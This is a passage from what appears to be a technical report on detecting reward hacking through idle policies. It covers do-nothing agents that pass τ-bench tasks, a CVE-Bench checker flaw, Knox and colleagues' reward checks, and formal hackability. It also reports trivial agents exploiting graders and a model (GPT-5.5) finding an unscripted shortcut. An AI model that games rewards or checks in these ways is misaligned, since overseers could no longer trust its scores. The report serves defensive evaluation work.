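This fault is the opposite of the one in the cart's ratio. All nine rewards evidently score a successful trip above idling, since under each of them there is some crash rate at which driving scores higher than staying parked. All nine would therefore have passed a test that compared only idling with success. A designer who corrects idleness by adding a large reward for movement can easily introduce the error that Knox and colleagues found, so the scripts need to include a harmful failure as well as an idle episode.

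### How much risk the reward accepts

The two rewards that ranked the crash correctly failed a stricter test. Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed and the rest crash halfway, driving and idling are equally good when

idle = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

where each word stands for the return of that episode. This rearranges to

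p/(1 − p) = (idle − crash)/(success − idle)

which is the number of successful trips needed for each crash. Suppose a route is 10 km long and the car earns 10 points per kilometre, with a penalty of 100 for a collision. Success then earns 100, idling 0 and the halfway crash −50. The ratio is 0.5, so the reward accepts one successful trip for every two crashes, or one crash every 10 km. Demanding 100,000 km per crash would take a penalty of a million points (own arithmetic).

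Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 4,666 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

With a crash penalty of a million points, a car that still crashes every 1,000 km earns the most reward by staying parked, so it may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to fixing it with a permanently lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

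### Partial credit and the remaining checks

Even with a fixed denominator, a reward can give too much credit for stopping early. Knox and colleagues consider paying a car for the share of its route that it completes. Under this reward, a car that always stops halfway earns as much on average as one that finishes half its trips and never starts the others. They would much rather use the second service for their own commutes, because it is better to have a ride cancelled at home than to be left halfway to work. The cart has the same problem if half a delivery is worth nothing to the customer.

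Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including the preference ranking and the risk calculation. The table lists the other six, along with examples involving inaction that were added for this report.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payments for how to act, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A bonus for moving that the cart can collect without arriving |
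| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour after training that the reward encourages | A car that blocks the motorway ramp |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Questions left unanswered |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for energy and motor power that together favour standing |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the trained policy looks right | A weight that gets one robot walking but leaves a heavier one idle |
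| Incomplete description | A missing reward formula, discount factor, time step or rule for ending episodes | No stated value for 0/0 |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on shaping or loopholes as a fault in the reward, and a failure on the other four checks as a warning. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. In all eight cases where authors described how they designed their reward, they had tuned it by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers chosen for close study fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

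### Step 3: Run a do-nothing agent through the real scoring code

Code can score inaction differently from the formula on paper, because it adds guard constants, default values and rules for missing data. Some tasks also have no formula to work through by hand. In both cases, the tester can run an agent that does nothing and check its score.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, which tests language models as customer-service agents. The agent gets company rules and a database, and handles requests from a simulated customer. The scoring code then checks whether the database ends in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain required text.

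An agent that returned without doing anything passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35 percent. The agent that did nothing also passed 6 percent of the retail tasks.

The do-nothing agent passes because τ-bench includes requests that the agent must refuse. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no particular text in the reply, so the grading code can't distinguish a correct refusal from silence.

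The GPT-4o agent's 35 percent score is therefore hard to interpret. The agent could have solved 56 percent of the possible tasks and failed every impossible one, or passed nearly all the impossible tasks and solved almost none of the others (own arithmetic). Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show how many of the possible tasks it solved.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that did no work but output the entire database. It scored 40 percent on the airline tasks and 9.6 percent on the retail tasks. It gained the extra points on tasks where the code searches the reply for a piece of text from the database. Requiring some text in every reply would therefore stop the silent agent but could help this one.

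Zhu and colleagues carried out their repair on a different benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. One of its checks counted an attack as successful if a particular command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not executed it. Correcting this removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. Their checklist for benchmarks like τ-bench includes using correct end states that trivial changes can't reach and publishing the scores of trivial agents. Only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed had a published score of this kind.

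A designer can use the same test on a training reward. The easiest way is to run three agents: one that takes the null action until time runs out, one that stops at the first opportunity, and one that produces a lot of output without attempting the task. For GPU kernels, the equivalent is to submit an empty program, which would reveal a checker that leaves the correct answer in memory.

### Step 4: Plot each term beside the undivided quantity

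During training, the designer should plot each reward term separately, next to the quantity achieved before any division, such as metres walked, cars arrived or questions answered correctly. Suppose the cart's average trip goes from 4 m on 24 J to 2 m on 8 J and then to 1 cm on 0.01 J. The energy ratio improves from −6 to −4 to −0.5 (own arithmetic), and only the distance plot shows that the cart has almost stopped moving. The reward for Che and colleagues' question-answering model also rose as the model stopped answering.

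*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* includes a plot of this kind, which compares the rat's actual speed with its target speed and shows that an earlier method couldn't keep up with targets above 0.5 m/s. The reward alone would be harder to interpret. With a target of 1 m/s, a rat running at 0.5 m/s earns 0.5 if the reward divides by v*, but a motionless rat also earns 0.5 if the reward divides by 2v*. Drawing the idle score from step 1 as a horizontal line on the reward plot prevents this confusion.

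Averages can also hide a failed run. Bhattasali and colleagues repeatedly trained a standard neural network to walk, each time from a different random starting point. Of three runs they examined closely, one produced a good walk, one a limp and one a shuffle along the floor. The average performance curve did not show these differences. The designer should therefore plot each run separately and split the results by difficulty. Liang and colleagues' robot stood still only at high commanded speeds, so an average over all speeds could have hidden the failure.

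If the achieved quantity falls, either the reward or the training may be at fault. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with the bad behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and scoring both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward has a loophole; if the corrected version does, training has probably got stuck. They point out that this is often hard to judge from papers. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, only three reported the return of the trained policies.

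Changing the reward in response to these plots is a form of trial-and-error design. The new reward may suit only the learning algorithm and training time used in the test, so the designer should repeat the earlier steps after every change.

### What passing the test proves

Skalse and colleagues' formal definition makes clear what the comparison with idling can prove. Take a true reward, a proxy reward and a set of policies. The pair of rewards is hackable on that set if it contains two policies, A and B, for which

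true return of A < true return of B, and proxy return of A > proxy return of B

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable on that set.

The smallest useful set of policies to test is {idle, success}, where success has the higher true return. A proxy reward is hackable on this set exactly when it gives idling the higher return. The cart's energy ratio fails this test, while a reward of 3 per metre minus energy passes.

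A tie between the finished task and idling also meets the definition of unhackable, because both inequalities are strict. If the reward is 2 per metre minus energy, the full trip and idling both score 0. The pair is unhackable on this set, but the reward gives the cart no incentive to move. Even a constant reward is unhackable. The designer should therefore require success to score clearly higher than idling, which is a stronger condition than the definition.

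The result also applies only to the policies in the set. Accuracy over attempted questions, with a guard constant, passes on {idle, success}, but adding the model that answers only ten easy questions makes the pair hackable. CARLA's original driving score also passes on {idle, success} but fails when the set includes a car that parks early.

A designer can find faults of this kind fairly easily by varying the amount of work in small steps and checking that the score rises at each step. For example, the designer can score the cart at 0, 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent of the track, or the model at different numbers of attempted questions. On CARLA's long routes, this test would have shown that a typical car's score peaks at around a tenth of the distance.

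No list of scripts can rule out every shortcut. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically, so a useful proxy will almost always be hackable. Passing the test rules out one failure, but a policy can still find a trick that nobody scripted, as GPT-5.5 did with its ReLU program.

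One way to check whether a policy can satisfy a reward by doing nothing is to train a policy on that reward and ask people to judge the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a proxy reward as misspecified if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the best possible policy. The paper's method trains a policy on the proxy and collects judgements on whether that policy's episodes are better or worse than those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to add to the reward, and repeats these steps.

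When a judgement contradicts the proxy, the method tends to lower the worse episode's reward rather than raise the better one's. This helps with idle policies, because the proxy gives them too much reward. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer judgements. However, a statistical model supplied the judgements in these experiments, and real people may be less consistent. The method can correct only shortcuts that appear in the episodes it compares.

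### Tasks in which inaction is right

The procedure so far assumes that doing nothing is wrong, but this is sometimes correct. A reward is also faulty if it penalises a car for waiting at a red light, or a robot for staying still when its commanded speed is zero.

Both target-speed rewards need a separate rule when the target is zero, because a guard constant of 0.01 m/s in the denominator would make them far too strict. Under the version that divides by v*, a standing robot that sways at 1 cm/s would earn 0, the same as if it had ignored the command. Dividing by a fixed 0.5 m/s instead would give it 0.98 (own arithmetic).

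To test whether a policy does nothing for the right reason, the designer can pair each task in which inaction is correct with one in which it is wrong. The two tasks should differ only in the fact that determines whether inaction is correct.

| Inaction is right | Inaction is wrong |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed of 0 | Commanded speed of 0.5 m/s, from the same posture |
| Red light at an empty junction | Green light at the same junction |
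| Refund request for a non-refundable ticket | The same request for a refundable ticket |

An idle policy passes every task on the left and fails every task on the right. If the test counts a pair only when the policy passes both tasks, the idle policy scores 0, and so does an agent that grants every refund. If each task were scored separately, both would get 50 percent. The policies in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments that learned to wait at green lights would also have failed the traffic-light pair.

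Training needs a different mix of possible and impossible tasks. If the two are equally common and each task is scored separately, an agent that attempts everything can never outscore one that does nothing, even if it solves every possible task. Where 38 percent of the tasks are impossible, as in the airline set, it must solve more than 61 percent of the possible ones to score higher. Where 10 percent are impossible, it must solve just over 11 percent (own arithmetic). A designer who wants a weak agent to start trying should therefore begin with few impossible tasks and add more once the agent can solve the others.

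Even when the right outcome is no change, the right behaviour usually involves some work. A standing robot has to keep its balance, and a car waiting on a slope has to hold the brake. The airline agent has to look up the ticket and tell the customer that a refund isn't possible. The scripts for these tasks should therefore include both the correct response and the null action. The correct response should score higher, but on τ-bench's refund task the two score the same.
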